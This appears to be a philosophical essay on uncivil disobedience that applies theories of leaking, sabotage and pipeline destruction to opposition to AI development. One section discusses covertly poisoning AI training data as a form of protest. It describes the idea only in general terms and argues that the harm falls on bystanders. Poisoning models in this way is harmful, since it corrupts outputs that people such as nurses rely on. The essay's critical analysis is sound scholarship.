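Delmas requires resisters to pursue worthy ends by proportionate means, and to respect everyone's interests in life and bodily integrity, in choosing the values that shape their lives, and in a stable and secure system of rights. She does not offer a complete test for when an uncivil act is justified. The Deacons for Defense and Justice, an armed group that protected civil rights workers in the American South, and the Ku Klux Klan both used force outside the law. By her account, the Deacons harmed only people who were trying to harm others, while the Klan used excessive violence for a horrifying purpose.

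Delmas sets extra conditions for people who leak government secrets. Leaking must be a last resort, though a leaker may count colleagues' earlier attempts to raise the matter internally towards meeting this condition. The leaker must also take care to limit the harm disclosure could do.

Amna Akbar, a law professor who responds to Delmas in Schwartzberg's volume, worries that the requirement to respect a stable system of rights could rule out the changes that radical movements want, because existing rights protect existing inequalities, including racial ones. Akbar's point is fair where the rights belong to a landlord or a prison company. But the requirement also protects people whom a movement might sacrifice for its cause, and a movement that fears human extinction would be more tempted than most to sacrifice them.

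Delmas also denies that anyone has a moral right to violent or harmful uncivil disobedience, though she thinks some of it is justified. So someone who secretly destroys property for a mistaken cause lacks the protection that Brownlee's right to civil disobedience would give a mistaken but restrained protester.

### Lai and Brennan

Lai describes an "Orthodox View" of disobedience in reasonably just societies. It holds that civil disobedience is sometimes justified, because it serves the values that normally support obeying the law, but that uncivil disobedience never is. Lai argues that the first claim undermines the second, because a leak or an act of environmental sabotage can sometimes serve those values better than a sit-in. Anyone who accepts the orthodox defence of civil disobedience must therefore either accept some uncivil disobedience too or give up that defence.

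He applies this to theories that base the duty to obey on good results and to theories that base it on democratic procedure. The procedural theories are harder for him because sabotage doesn't look much like deliberation. He replies that if a law against environmental sabotage was passed solely under the influence of the companies it protects, it did not come from an inclusive decision. He also argues that uncivil acts don't always do more harm than civil ones. Protesters who occupy an airport runway can disrupt travel around the world, while a leak may only embarrass a government. He thinks harm is also easier to justify when it falls on the people responsible for the wrong.

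Jason Brennan argues from self-defence and the defence of others in *When All Else Fails* (2018). His "moral parity thesis" holds that people may resist wrongs by government officials under the same conditions as they may resist wrongs by private persons. If they may deceive a private kidnapper to protect his victim, for example, they may also deceive an official who is committing an equally unjust act.

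Suppose a law forbids leaving water for migrants in a desert, and an officer asks a volunteer where she has hidden some. Delmas would say that the volunteer may have a duty to keep the secret, because lives depend on it. Lai would say that if the duty to rescue normally gives her reason to obey the law, it now gives her reason to disobey. He takes no position on whether there is a general duty to obey or on whether justified disobedience is ever required. Brennan would ask whether she may lie to a private person who meant to pour the water away. If so, he would say, she may also lie to the officer. William Smith notes in *The Ethics of (Un)Civil Resistance* (2019), his review of Brennan and Delmas, that Brennan does not present resistance as a duty.

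AI companies are already private, so Brennan's thesis adds little to the case against them. It would mainly help protesters answer the objection that the government permits the companies' work, since Brennan holds that official permission can't oblige people to tolerate an unjust threat. But the protesters would first have to show that developing AI is an unjust threat, and Smith points out that Brennan never specifies which threats justify defensive action.

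### Does incivility destroy trust?

People in a diverse democracy have to live with citizens they disagree with. Defenders of civility say that open, restrained protest shows a willingness to do so. The political theorist Andrew Sabl thinks that even victims of severe oppression have reason to disobey civilly. In his view, a dominant group that already treats its own members fairly may learn to treat others the same way, and violence could make that harder.

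Delmas accepts that riots and coercive strikes can damage these bonds but thinks the damage is sometimes worth doing. She has in mind a society that promises everyone equal status, denies it to some people, and does not see this as unjust. Polite protest can help the majority keep believing in a friendship that the excluded have never experienced. ACT UP activists made that belief harder to sustain when they stormed and heckled public events during the AIDS crisis. She thinks such acts have some value even if nobody in the majority listens, because they express justified distrust and solidarity among the oppressed.

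Her reply is persuasive about people society excludes, but it helps American opponents of AI much less, because they have the same political rights as other citizens. They may have lost arguments, or not yet won them, without being treated as lesser citizens. If they deceive people, they damage a trust they benefit from, and they can't claim that trust was an illusion.

### Does secrecy remove accountability?

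A secret protester can't be questioned, sued or asked to pay for a broken lock, as an open one can. Brownlee would add that the secret protester has avoided the risks that make an open protester's conviction credible. Lai answers by separating the publicity of a person from the publicity of an act. He argues that the morally important thing is for people to know what was done and be able to judge it. The person responsible can follow the public debate and learn what others think of her act without giving her name. He calls this "anonymous publicity".

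For example, burglars exposed COINTELPRO, the FBI's programme of spying on and disrupting political groups, by stealing more than a thousand documents from a bureau office and giving them to reporters. Readers could judge what the FBI had been doing without knowing the burglars' names. The programme ended after the *Washington Post* reported on it.

Lai's answer is weaker when judging the act depends on knowing who did it. A competitor or speculator might damage a company for profit and claim to be acting on principle. Nobody can test that claim while he stays anonymous, and anyone he injures cannot seek compensation from him. Secrecy is therefore easier to accept when the act injures nobody and produces evidence that others can check.

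### Does the theory encourage people who are wrong?

Everyone who breaks the law on principle believes she is resisting a real wrong. Smith raises a version of this worry against Brennan, objecting that he can't tell whether, or when, Brennan would regard compulsory taxation as an unjust threat to property that people may resist by illegally avoiding tax. A libertarian and a socialist could both accept the moral parity thesis and use it to defend opposite acts.

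Delmas and Lai can reply that their arguments justify only people who are right about the injustice and about what is needed to stop it. Armed vigilantes who patrol the Mexican border aren't justified just because they believe they are. Lai still asks for some understanding of sincere lawbreakers who misjudge whether their act was necessary or proportionate. He would treat them differently from ordinary criminals and ask what failings in society drove them to it.

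This reply is sound as a standard for judging acts afterwards, but it is less useful to a person deciding what to do, who has only her own judgement to rely on. The norms of civility offer some protection if that judgement is bad, because others can argue with a protester who sits in a doorway, and can remove her. The philosopher Peter Singer describes civil disobedience as a "plea for reconsideration", and Delmas draws on him to contrast civil disobedients with government leakers, who act alone and can't take a secret back once it is out. The less certain people can be about a danger, the more reason they have to choose methods that others can correct. Smith, who is sympathetic to both books, also thinks the tradition of civil disobedience is still relevant.

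### The four grounds and AI development

The natural duty of justice gives opponents of AI a reason to help create public control over a dangerous industry. Lobbying and testimony serve that purpose directly. A leak might serve it too, if legislators could not otherwise learn what they need to know, but secretly disabling a company's equipment would not create any institution to control the industry.

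Fairness creates duties mostly for insiders. If companies profit by exposing strangers to danger, engineers and shareholders who profit too have a duty to stop or to help put things right. They can often do so lawfully, by resigning, selling their shares or funding work on safety. A retired teacher who earns nothing from AI is not exploiting anyone, so fairness requires little of her.

The argument from political membership applies to members of a political community who are denied an equal say. Americans worried about AI have an equal say, so it does not cover them. It does not cover a student in Nairobi either, because although she has no vote in American elections, she is not a member of that community. She would have to rely on the broader ground that Bertram identifies, that nobody may treat her life as worthless. That is a serious complaint, but a company that endangers its own staff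 along with everyone else is being reckless more than it is treating her life as worthless.

The duty to rescue looks more promising because it doesn't depend on citizenship or profit. It applies to anyone who can save others from great danger without taking on an unreasonable burden. But AI differs from the desert case in several ways.

The peril is only probable, but this alone doesn't cancel the duty, since a lifeguard should swim out to someone who may or may not be drowning. The rescuer also needs good reason to think that her act will help. This requirement is easy to overlook when the danger is extinction, because even a tiny reduction in risk can seem to justify almost anything. With about 8 billion people alive, an act that reduced the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. But nobody can measure so small an effect, or even be sure that it is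 a reduction. A covert attack might lead a company to hide its safety problems more carefully or give the lead to a more reckless rival. If the attack raised the risk by one in a million instead, 8,000 more people would die on average. Multiplying 8 billion lives by a guess about the risk doesn't show that an act would help, so a rescuer needs a plausible account of how it would make people safer.

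The peril from AI is also disputed, unlike that of a person without water in the desert. A would-be rescuer is more like someone who wants to break down a neighbour's door because she smells smoke, while other people in the street, including some firefighters, say it is steam. She may be right to break in if she has no time to ask, but if she has months, she should first try to convince them or have the house inspected. She could reply that the months may run out, but people dispute the deadline too, which is the same difficulty that Rawls's exception for extreme cases faces.

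The danger is spread over everyone, and so is the duty to act, which makes it hard to say why any particular person must do so. Most plausibly, the duty falls most heavily on people with knowledge or abilities that others lack, such as an employee who has seen alarming test results. The people being rescued may also disagree about whether they want to be. A drowning man usually wants help, but a patient who hopes that AI will find a cure for her disease might prefer to take the risk. A rescuer may act without consent when there is no way to ask, as with an unconscious man, but citizens can be asked through elections, though slowly and imperfectly.

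Finally, rescue can harm third parties. The Samaritan duty limits what rescuers have to give up, but gives little guidance on what they may take from others. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. Most people think he acts permissibly and owes the owner compensation. They would judge him differently if he threw the owner into the snow. Delmas's sanctuary workers hardly face this problem, since they threaten nobody else's interests. A person who covertly damages an AI system may harm users who depend on it, and she can't compensate them if she stays hidden.

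The duty to rescue can therefore hold under uncertainty, but it supports a narrower range of acts than one might expect from the size of the feared disaster. It best supports acts that would clearly help, put little burden on bystanders and leave others able to decide for themselves.

### Leaking a company's secrets

An engineer might find that her company's tests revealed a serious danger and that its executives told the public the opposite. If she reports this to her managers and they ignore her, she should normally tell a regulator next, which is often lawful. If the regulator lacks the power or the will to act, she might secretly give the documents to a journalist.

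There is a strong case that her leak is justified on Delmas's conditions. She has tried milder means, and she can take care to remove colleagues' names and anything that would help others build a dangerous system. Readers can check the documents without knowing who supplied them. She doesn't have to prove that AI will cause extinction, because the deception would be wrong even if the danger turned out to be manageable. Legislators and the public would still decide what to do about it.

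Delmas wrote her conditions for leaks of government secrets, which officials keep under powers that the public has, at least in theory, given them. A company's right to secrecy rests on property and contract, so someone who leaks a company's secret does not override a democratic decision about that secret. The leaker does break a promise to her employer, and may make colleagues more reluctant to write down their worries. These are real harms, though usually smaller than the harm of leaving the public deceived about a serious danger.

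The same argument would not justify releasing the model itself. Someone who thinks a system could kill people can hardly claim to be rescuing them by giving it to everyone, and she could never take it back. Nor would it justify publishing trade secrets just to hurt the company, since the public would learn nothing about the danger and less careful competitors might benefit. An engineer who dislikes her company's plans but finds no deception or concealed danger has a much weaker reason to leak than to resign and say why.

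### Spoiling training data

Developers train AI models on huge collections of text and images, many of them taken from the internet. Someone who opposes this could plant misleading material in the hope that models trained on it will work badly. Doing so isn't always disobedience. An artist who alters her own pictures so that a company can't usefully copy them may break no law, and she is mainly protecting her work. But secretly corrupting someone else's data collection to damage the models built from it is both sabotage and covert lawbreaking.

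A saboteur who says she is slowing down a dangerous technology usually can't know which models will absorb the material, what they will learn from it or who will rely on them. A nurse checking a dose could get a wrong answer from a system that has nothing to do with superintelligence. Researchers who use the same collection for harmless purposes would suffer too. These harms fall on people who did not create the danger, and could violate the interest in life and bodily integrity that Delmas requires resisters to respect.

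Corrupted data might also make a model less predictable without making it less powerful, which is close to what opponents of AI fear. This kind of sabotage usually works only while nobody notices it, whereas a leak works by becoming public. It therefore lacks even Lai's anonymous publicity, because people can't judge an act they don't know about. The saboteur could announce it afterwards so that users could protect themselves, but the developer would then try to remove the material, and she would lose most of the delay she had hoped for.

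## Malm's argument for sabotaging fossil fuel infrastructure

Andreas Malm, a Swedish scholar of human ecology at Lund University, argues in *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021) that the climate movement should add sabotage of fossil fuel infrastructure to its marches and sit-ins. This sabotage is more open than secretly spoiling training data, because a person who damages a pipeline can't hide the damage from its owner and usually wants the public to know why she did it. Despite its title, the book contains no instructions. Malm starts from a remark by the writer John Lanchester, who in 2007 found it "strange and striking" that climate activists had never committed terrorism. Malm thinks the activists' strict commitment to non-violence is a mistake, though he doesn't want them to become terrorists.

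### The steps of the argument

Malm's case has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Burning fossil fuels is already causing grave harm, and the harm will grow for as long as emissions continue.
2. Decades of lawful and peaceful protest have not stopped companies from investing in new mines, pipelines and power stations.
3. Past movements that won, such as those for women's suffrage, for civil rights and against apartheid, had militant wings that helped them win.
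4. People may destroy property to prevent grave harm, even where they may not injure anyone.
5. The climate movement should therefore add sabotage to its peaceful methods.

Few climate scientists would dispute the first premise. The Carnegie Endowment's *Why Don't More Climate Activists Turn to Sabotage?* (2025) supports the second, noting that emissions are still rising more than thirty years after governments signed a climate treaty. Activists have helped to cancel some projects, but companies have built many others. This shows that peaceful protest has not been enough so far, but not that sabotage would do better.

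Malm stresses new investment because companies build pipelines and power stations to run for decades and will resist closing them early. He hopes that sabotage would make investors hesitate. He believes only states can dismantle the fossil fuel industry, and he sees sabotage as a way to make them act. His argument therefore depends heavily on the third premise, about how past movements won.

### Luxury emissions and other limits

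Malm borrows a distinction between luxury and subsistence emissions from the philosopher Henry Shue. A family that burns fuel to cook dinner produces subsistence emissions, while the owner of a superyacht produces luxury emissions. Malm wants activists to target luxury emissions first, because rich people could give them up without losing anything they need. He once took part in a campaign that temporarily disabled SUVs in wealthy districts of Stockholm.

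He also strongly condemns violence meant to hurt or kill people, according to FARSIGHT's magazine article *The Ethics of Ecological Sabotage*. He criticises protests that burden the wrong people. In October 2019, for example, activists from Extinction Rebellion, a climate group known for mass civil disobedience, climbed onto a train at Canning Town in east London during the morning rush hour. They enraged commuters who were using one of the least polluting ways to get to work.

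Malm's distinction between luxury and subsistence emissions is easier to apply to a yacht than to a pipeline, because the same pipeline may supply oil for yachts, school buses and ambulances. For pipelines, he has to rely mainly on his other argument, that new infrastructure commits everyone to decades of further emissions. That argument is strongest before a project opens, when nobody depends on it yet.

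### Is destroying property violence?

Malm accepts that destroying property is violence, although he considers it far less serious than violence against people. Arridge (2023), in *Should We Blow Up a Pipeline?*, also calls sabotage "violence against property". Most people would say that a man who smashes a shop window has acted violently. On this view, sabotage can't be civil disobedience as Rawls defined it, and a group that has promised to remain non-violent breaks its promise if its members wreck a machine.

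Many saboteurs reply that only living things can suffer violence. Manson (2024) reports in *Eco-sabotage as Defensive Activism* that Paul Watson, who founded the Sea Shepherd Conservation Society, describes the group's approach, which has included sabotaging whaling expeditions, as "aggressive non-violence". If Watson is right, a pacifist can damage a ship without betraying her principles. But this view makes it easy to overlook the people who depend on the damaged property. For example, patients may die if someone disables a hospital's power supply, even if the saboteur touches only equipment.

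Gene Sharp, an American theorist of non-violent struggle, and Candice Delmas put property destruction in a third category, separate from violence against people and from non-violent action. Sharp still advised non-violent movements to avoid it, because it can injure people by accident, usually requires secrecy and invites repression. Delmas considers sabotage uncivil but not necessarily violent.

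Whether sabotage is called violence has practical consequences. Researchers have found that non-violent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones, but they mostly compared peaceful movements with armed ones, so their finding counts directly against sabotage only if sabotage is grouped with armed struggle. The word also affects how the state treats saboteurs. Manson reports that the US government classes environmental sabotage as terrorism. He objects that this equates damaging a machine with bombing civilians, and that it may encourage activists to commit worse crimes because they expect to be punished as terrorists anyway.

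Lai and Lim (2023), in *Environmental Activism and the Fairness of Costs Argument for Uncivil Disobedience*, defend some sabotage but warn against counting it as civil disobedience. If it did count, a moral right to civil disobedience, such as the one Brownlee defends, would allow people to destroy solar farms if they wrongly thought that solar panels harm the environment.

The third category is the most useful because it separates damage to property from harm to people, and the two call for different justifications. A company can usually replace a digger, and a court can order the saboteur to pay for it, but nobody can replace a life. But damaging something that people need to stay alive or safe endangers them, so a saboteur who does it has to meet the stricter standard for harming people, whatever she intended.

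### The sabotage of the Dakota Access Pipeline

The Dakota Access Pipeline runs 1,172 miles from North Dakota to Illinois and can carry 750,000 barrels of oil a day. Indigenous groups objected that it threatened their water and desecrated culturally important land, and thousands of people joined protests against it in 2016. Soon after Donald Trump took office in January 2017, he ordered officials to speed up their review of the project, and construction resumed.

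Jessica Reznicek and Ruby Montoya, members of the pacifist Catholic Worker movement, repeatedly damaged construction machinery and parts of the unfinished pipeline in 2016 and 2017. According to the Carnegie Endowment article, their public statement focused on oil spills and on corporations' treatment of land, water and people, though their attorney emphasised that they also wanted to halt climate change. Their case therefore tests Malm's argument only in part, since a spill would threaten people living near the pipeline even if its oil did not affect the climate.

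The two women acted in secret, then confessed publicly on 24 July 2017. They said they had never threatened human life and had first tried public hearings, petitions for environmental review, marches, boycotts, hunger strikes and civil disobedience. Both later pleaded guilty to conspiring to damage an energy facility. A federal judge sentenced Reznicek to eight years in prison in 2021 and Montoya to six in 2022.

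The judge lengthened the sentences with a terrorism enhancement, a federal sentencing rule for certain crimes committed to influence a government through intimidation or coercion, or to retaliate against it. Reznicek argued on appeal that she had acted against a private company. The appeal court upheld her sentence in 2022 without ruling on this argument, because the judge had said she would have imposed eight years anyway. The two women had complained in their statement that the government would not listen, so the judge had some basis for thinking they wanted to influence it, although most people would expect a terrorist to have threatened somebody.

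The sabotage did not stop the pipeline, which opened in June 2017, before the women confessed, and went on operating. Lai and Lim report a delay of several weeks and alleged costs of more than $3 million. Manson cites estimates from Stop Fossil Fuels, an advocacy group, of about two months' delay and about $6 million in damage, but he does not vouch for them. Even $6 million was only about 0.16 per cent of the pipeline's $3.78 billion budget, and Stop Fossil Fuels thought that insurance had probably covered the damage.

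Stop Fossil Fuels also calculated that the two women had stopped 30 million barrels of oil. That calculation counts delayed oil as permanently stopped. If the pipeline eventually closes two months later than it otherwise would have, it will have delivered the same oil two months late. Some of the oil may also have travelled by rail during the delay. The sabotage may have prevented some emissions, but nobody has shown that it did, and the two women were sentenced to a total of 14 years in prison.

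### Sabotage as the defence of others

Malm is more interested in strategy than in why a pipeline's owners may lose their right to have it left alone. Arridge offers a reason based on the ethics of self-defence. Suppose Bob attacks a stranger in the street and will break her arm unless she breaks his little finger. She doesn't wrong him by breaking it, because his attack has made him liable to defensive harm that is proportionate and would be effective. A passer-by could break his finger on her behalf for the same reason.

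According to Arridge, the largest oil companies are in Bob's position. They have known for decades that their products do severe harm, and they lobbied against laws that would have encouraged alternatives. Companies make decisions through their boards, so it makes sense to hold them responsible as companies. Damage to a company's equipment is small compared with the harm that climate change does to people. Arridge concludes that effective and proportionate sabotage is "pro tanto" justified, meaning that there is a real moral reason for it, which other considerations may still outweigh. In 2008, a British jury acquitted six activists of criminal damage to the Kingsnorth coal power station after they made a similar argument, that burning coal would cause greater damage to property elsewhere.

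One difficulty is that most of an oil company's emissions come from customers who burn its fuel. Arridge replies that the companies, unlike ordinary consumers, had the power to start a move to cleaner energy. This reply is convincing about companies that hid what they knew or obstructed new laws, but less so about the mere sale of fuel that hospitals and farmers still need.

Most philosophers also think that a defender must choose the least harmful means of stopping an attack. Arridge considers this too strict. He imagines a ticklish attacker whom the victim could stop with a feather, but she has no way of knowing this. She surely doesn't wrong him by hitting him instead. Arridge therefore asks only that defensive harm be effective, given what the defender can know and how likely each option is to succeed. A long peaceful campaign might do less harm than sabotage, but on his view activists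 need not prefer it if it is much less likely to work.

The feather example shows that people acting in defense may rely on what they reasonably believe, which many supporters of the stricter rule accept, but not that they may skip a milder method they know about. The victim of a street attack has a second or two to decide, whereas a political movement has years to find out which of its methods work.

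Arridge accepts that harm to innocent bystanders can make an otherwise justified act wrong. For example, the stranger may not break Bob's finger if that would seriously injure somebody nearby. He notes that sabotage could raise oil prices and hurt the poorest people most, and he gives two tentative answers. First, the saboteur may not be responsible for such effects, because governments and markets come between her act and the rise in price. Second, a temporary harm to people alive now might be worth a much greater benefit to future generations.

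Neither answer is satisfactory. If other people's choices relieve a saboteur of responsibility for higher prices, they should also relieve an oil company of responsibility for emissions from fuel that its customers chose to burn, and Arridge's case against the companies would fail. His second answer gives up the main advantage of an argument from self-defence, which is that it justifies harming those who are liable to harm. A poor household that can no longer afford heating is not liable, because it has attacked nobody.

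Arridge leaves open whether sabotage works in practice. He says it could work by halting a harmful activity directly or by making similar projects look like bad investments, and he refers readers to Malm for a detailed answer. Arridge therefore supplies a moral argument that Malm's case lacks, but relies on Malm for the evidence that sabotage succeeds. In the Dakota Access case, the main difficulty is effectiveness rather than proportionality. The damage was small compared with the harm the women feared, but the company finished the pipeline and, as far as anyone can tell, paid little attention to the loss.

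### The democratic objection

A saboteur who attacks a legally permitted pipeline seems to deny her fellow citizens their equal say. Manson answers that sabotage is permissible only if it defends something whose value nobody can reasonably deny. He thinks basic human rights meet that standard, since citizens cannot authorise violating someone's right to life by voting for it.

He thinks other causes meet the standard less easily. Many people deny that animals have a right to life, so a saboteur who relies on that right imposes a contested moral view. Defending endangered species meets the standard somewhat more easily, because people regret extinctions and pay to prevent some of them, though they tolerate many others. Sabotage that prevents severe animal suffering is easier to justify, because many forms of cruelty are already illegal. Activists once broke into a University of Pennsylvania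 laboratory and exposed the suffering of baboons there. The public outcry led to the end of the experiments.

Manson also requires a reasonable chance of success, since "futile defense is no defense at all". The human-rights argument meets this condition less well than the argument from animal suffering, because nobody can identify a person who is alive because the Dakota Access Pipeline opened a few weeks late. By Manson's account, Japanese whalers admitted that Sea Shepherd's interference had kept them from catching hundreds of whales a year. Saving a whale is a success even if whaling continues elsewhere.

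Defenders of the two women can describe their success in other ways. They might say that the pipeline's emissions exceed any fair share, so preventing even some of them counts as success. Or they might present the sabotage as one part of a larger strategy, which Manson finds promising because no single act can stop climate change. But a strategy succeeds only if other people carry out the rest of it, so a saboteur can't claim its benefits for her own act unless she has good reason to think they will.

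Manson's answer to the democratic objection is also incomplete. Most supporters of the pipeline accept that people have a right to life, but doubt that closing one pipeline would save anyone, since other oil might replace what it carried. A saboteur who appeals to human rights therefore imposes her judgement about consequences on them, though not an unusual value. Dworkin saw the same difficulty in policy-based disobedience.

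Manson distinguishes sharply between damaging property and harming people. He argues that almost all environmental destruction depends on machines, so disabling the machine is nearly always enough and injuring its operator is unnecessary. He also considers killing disproportionate, partly because it would terrorise the public and give governments a reason to restrict civil liberties. He adds that if no argument could maintain this distinction, sabotage should never be permissible, because the same reasoning would permit murder.

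Manson also prefers milder acts to Reznicek and Montoya's sabotage of the Dakota Access pipeline. In 2016 five activists temporarily stopped the flow through four pipelines carrying oil from Canada. They warned the operators first and destroyed almost nothing. Minnesota courts would have let the defendants there argue that the act was necessary, but the trial judge acquitted them first. Because a mild method was available, Manson thinks Reznicek and Montoya needed a further reason to choose a more destructive one, although damage does take longer to undo than a shutdown. He concludes that a case can be made for their act but that it is "not straightforward".

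### Who should bear the cost of protest?

Lai and Lim compare the Dakota Access sabotage with a lawbreaking protest that damaged nothing. In 2019 Extinction Rebellion occupied transport hubs in Melbourne, Adelaide and Canberra to demand climate action. The protest inconvenienced schoolchildren, recent migrants and people who had deliberately left their cars at home, whereas the sabotage by Reznicek and Montoya imposed costs mainly on a company that stood to profit from the pipeline.

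Lai and Lim argue that this makes the sabotage fairer in one respect. Some injustices are nobody's fault, because even well-meant laws sometimes turn out to be unjust, and everybody can reasonably be asked to share the burden of ending them. But where a company created the injustice or profits from it, the company should bear that burden first. Unlike a commuter who loses a day's wages because of activists, a company responsible for the injustice cannot complain that it is bearing the burden of somebody else's wrong.

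They also suggest discounting a harm according to how responsible its victim is. The principle is plausible, since a thief who loses the tools he steals with has less to complain about than a passer-by who loses her own tools, but nobody has a reliable way of setting the discount. Suppose a road blockade costs commuters $50,000 in lost time, while an act of sabotage costs a company $200,000. If the company's loss is discounted by 90 per cent, it counts as only $20,000, and the sabotage is the lesser harm. If the discount is 50 per cent, the loss counts as $100,000, and the blockade is.

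Lai and Lim therefore think activists may sometimes have to try sabotage before civil disobedience, because civil disobedience would burden innocent people. Most defenders of sabotage instead call it a last resort, to be tried after civil disobedience has failed. Lai and Lim present their view as a conclusion about fairness alone, which other considerations could defeat.

Lai and Lim's argument is a good criticism of careless blockades, and Malm criticizes the Canning Town protest for a similar reason. The argument is weaker as a case for sabotage. The company that owns the damaged equipment may not bear the loss for long, because it can claim on its insurance or charge customers more. Workers may also lose shifts. And activists who want to burden only the responsible party have other choices, such as blocking the entrance to a mine instead of a railway station. Frontline Action on Coal,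 an Australian group that Lai and Lim also discuss, took this approach when it obstructed a mining company's trains and equipment. One contractor sought A$375,000 from the group's members.

Fairness also doesn't settle whether a protest is worthwhile. An act that achieves nothing still harms the company, even if activists chose their target fairly.

### What sabotage does to the saboteur

In *Virtue Ethics and Ecosabotage*, Pereplyotchik (2025) uses virtue ethics, a tradition that goes back to Aristotle and Confucius, to ask which character traits sabotage expresses and whether they belong to a good human life. He credits environmental saboteurs with compassion, courage, self-sacrifice and considerable ingenuity, but he also finds dogmatism, inflated egos, a fixation on doom and a desire for revenge among real and fictional examples.

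Pereplyotchik's main objection concerns friendship and family, which virtue ethicists consider essential to living well. A committed saboteur has to deceive the people closest to her and wonder whether her collaborators are informers or will testify against her. Members of the Earth Liberation Front, an American group known for destroying property, experienced such a betrayal when former comrades confessed to the authorities years later. He thinks this isolation damages a saboteur's life even if she succeeds and is never caught.

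He also thinks it is an intellectual failing to believe that a few people with a cause can alter a global industry. A person who reads about the future of the planet may start to think her own acts are historically important when they make almost no difference. A wise person would recognise how little she can do alone and join a broad movement instead.

The objection about isolation is weaker than it seems. People who hid refugees from the Nazis also lied to their neighbours and lived in fear of informers, and few would call their lives less admirable for it. The objection also applies only to saboteurs who spend a long time in secret, and Reznicek and Montoya confessed after several months. Pereplyotchik's test sets a standard that few lawful politicians could meet, because his ideal saboteur would need exceptional foresight and self-control and would act without any anger.

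His point about exaggerated importance is more useful because it identifies an error that good intentions make more likely. People who have risked prison for an act have a strong motive to believe that it mattered, which is a reason to be suspicious of the calculation that two women stopped 30 million barrels of oil.

### Did past movements win because of their militants?

Malm's third premise relies on what sociologists call the radical flank effect. Officials who would otherwise ignore a moderate group may negotiate with it if the alternative is dealing with militants. FARSIGHT cites the sociologist Herbert Haines, who found that moderate American civil rights groups received more funding as Black militancy grew. It also cites the anti-apartheid activist Dali Tambo, who argued that Gandhi's non-violence succeeded only because the British feared mass violence would follow. Militants can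 also discredit moderates, and researchers have tried to measure which effect is stronger.

The historical objection is that a movement can have a militant wing and win without the militancy causing the victory. British suffragettes suspended their campaign of destruction when war broke out in 1914, and Parliament gave some women the vote four years later. Historians still disagree about whether the earlier militancy helped. The African National Congress launched its armed wing in 1961 with a campaign of sabotage, and the South African government had imprisoned Nelson Mandela and many other leaders by 1964. Negotiations came more than two decades later, after strikes, township uprisings, foreign sanctions and the end of the Cold War. The armed struggle may have contributed, but it is hard to say how much.

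Malm also draws mainly on movements that won. Learning whether militancy helps would also require looking at movements that had militants and lost. The Earth Liberation Front destroyed a great deal of property in the 1990s and 2000s without winning much. Malm answers that the group acted alone, and that a radical flank needs a mass movement beside it. That may well be true, but his claim is hard to test if he credits militants with the victories and blames the failures on a missing mass movement, because then no case can count against militancy.

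The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that non-violent resistance campaigns since 1900 had succeeded about twice as often as violent ones. Malm replies that several supposedly non-violent campaigns involved riots or attacks on police stations, and that most of the campaigns tried to overthrow a government or expel an occupier, which is very different from closing down an industry. Both replies weaken the study as evidence against sabotage. But the second also weakens Malm's own examples, since none of the movements he cites had to replace a source of energy that almost everybody uses.

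Malm's examples raise another problem, because the militants in them did not always limit themselves to damaging property. The armed wing of the African National Congress killed civilians, and some Black Americans in the civil rights era carried guns to defend themselves. If militants helped by frightening the authorities, it was partly because the authorities feared bloodshed. Malm can reply that it would be wrong for activists to copy everything that worked in the past. That is true, but a campaign limited to property damage may then have less effect than the history suggests.

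Strategists have doubts about sabotage by the climate movement in particular. Ryan Gunderson and William Charles, whom the Carnegie Endowment article quotes, expect property destruction to reduce public support and provoke more repression than activists could survive. Laurence Delina, a philosopher, worries that the movement could not control its less principled members. Malm accepts that sabotage carries such risks, but answers that activists can limit them by choosing targets carefully and that continuing with methods that have failed is also dangerous.

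The hardest objection for Malm is that people produce and burn fossil fuels all over the world, with no small group of sites on which the rest depend. General Motors did have such sites, and its workers won recognition for their union in 1937 after occupying a few of them. Sabotage on a scale large enough to reduce fossil fuel use would probably raise energy prices, and price rises have often provoked protests against climate policy. Malm's belief that states must carry out the move away from fossil fuels answers part of this objection, since saboteurs would only need to persuade governments to act. But the move would take decades, and elected governments would need to keep voters' support throughout.

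Kevin Young, who has studied the movements against slavery and racial inequality and for labour rights, thinks they won by threatening the profits of powerful people through strikes, boycotts and other mass disruption. He agrees with Malm that appeals to conscience were not enough, but most of the methods he emphasises depend on many people refusing to cooperate and do not require destroying anything.

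## Whether disruptive and destructive protest wins support

Malm and Young draw their lessons from the histories of particular movements. Other researchers have compared large numbers of campaigns, studied how people voted near protests, and run experiments in which people read about different kinds of protest. Their results bear on whether a protest is justified as well as whether it is good strategy. If a blockade keeps people from a day's work and makes voters less willing to regulate AI, it fails the tests of success and proportionality.

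Some lawbreaking doesn't depend on public opinion. Someone who hides a runaway slave succeeds if the slave gets away, even if every neighbour disapproves. But most protesters against AI development hope to influence voters, legislators or company staff, so their success depends on how those people react.

### Four things a protest can change

A protest can draw attention to an issue. It can change what people think of the protesters, and how much they support more moderate groups with the same cause. It can also change policy, or at least public support for a policy. Researchers who call a protest effective or counterproductive often have only one of these outcomes in mind.

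The same protest can help its cause in some ways and hurt it in others. Suppose activists chain the doors of an AI company. More people hear that AI might be dangerous, but most of them dislike the activists. A few sign a petition from a milder group that looks sensible by comparison, and Congress does nothing. Someone could accurately say that the protest worked or that it backfired, depending on which of these outcomes they considered.

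Governments may also respond by punishing protest more harshly. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, therefore separate a protest's effects on its demand from its effects on the movement. A campaign could lead to harsher punishment for later protesters even if it doesn't reduce support for its demand.

### Violent and non-violent campaigns

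Chenoweth and Stephan, whose comparison of resistance campaigns Malm disputes, found that violent campaigns succeeded about 26 per cent of the time and non-violent ones about 53 per cent, according to figures cited in *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020). They think non-violent movements do better because they keep their legitimacy, attract a wider range of people and win over some of their opponents.

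Malm's objection that some campaigns counted as non-violent included riots is serious, because the figures don't show whether a largely peaceful movement does better or worse when some of its supporters smash windows. Movements may also take up arms because they face an unusually brutal government. Violent campaigns would then fail more often even if violence itself didn't reduce their chances.

### Protest and voting in the 1960s

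The political scientist Omar Wasow compared the effects of violent and non-violent Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near non-violent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 per cent. Violence begun by protesters had the opposite effect. He estimates that in 1968 it caused a shift of 1.5 to 7.9 per cent among white voters towards the Republicans, and that this probably won Richard Nixon the election.

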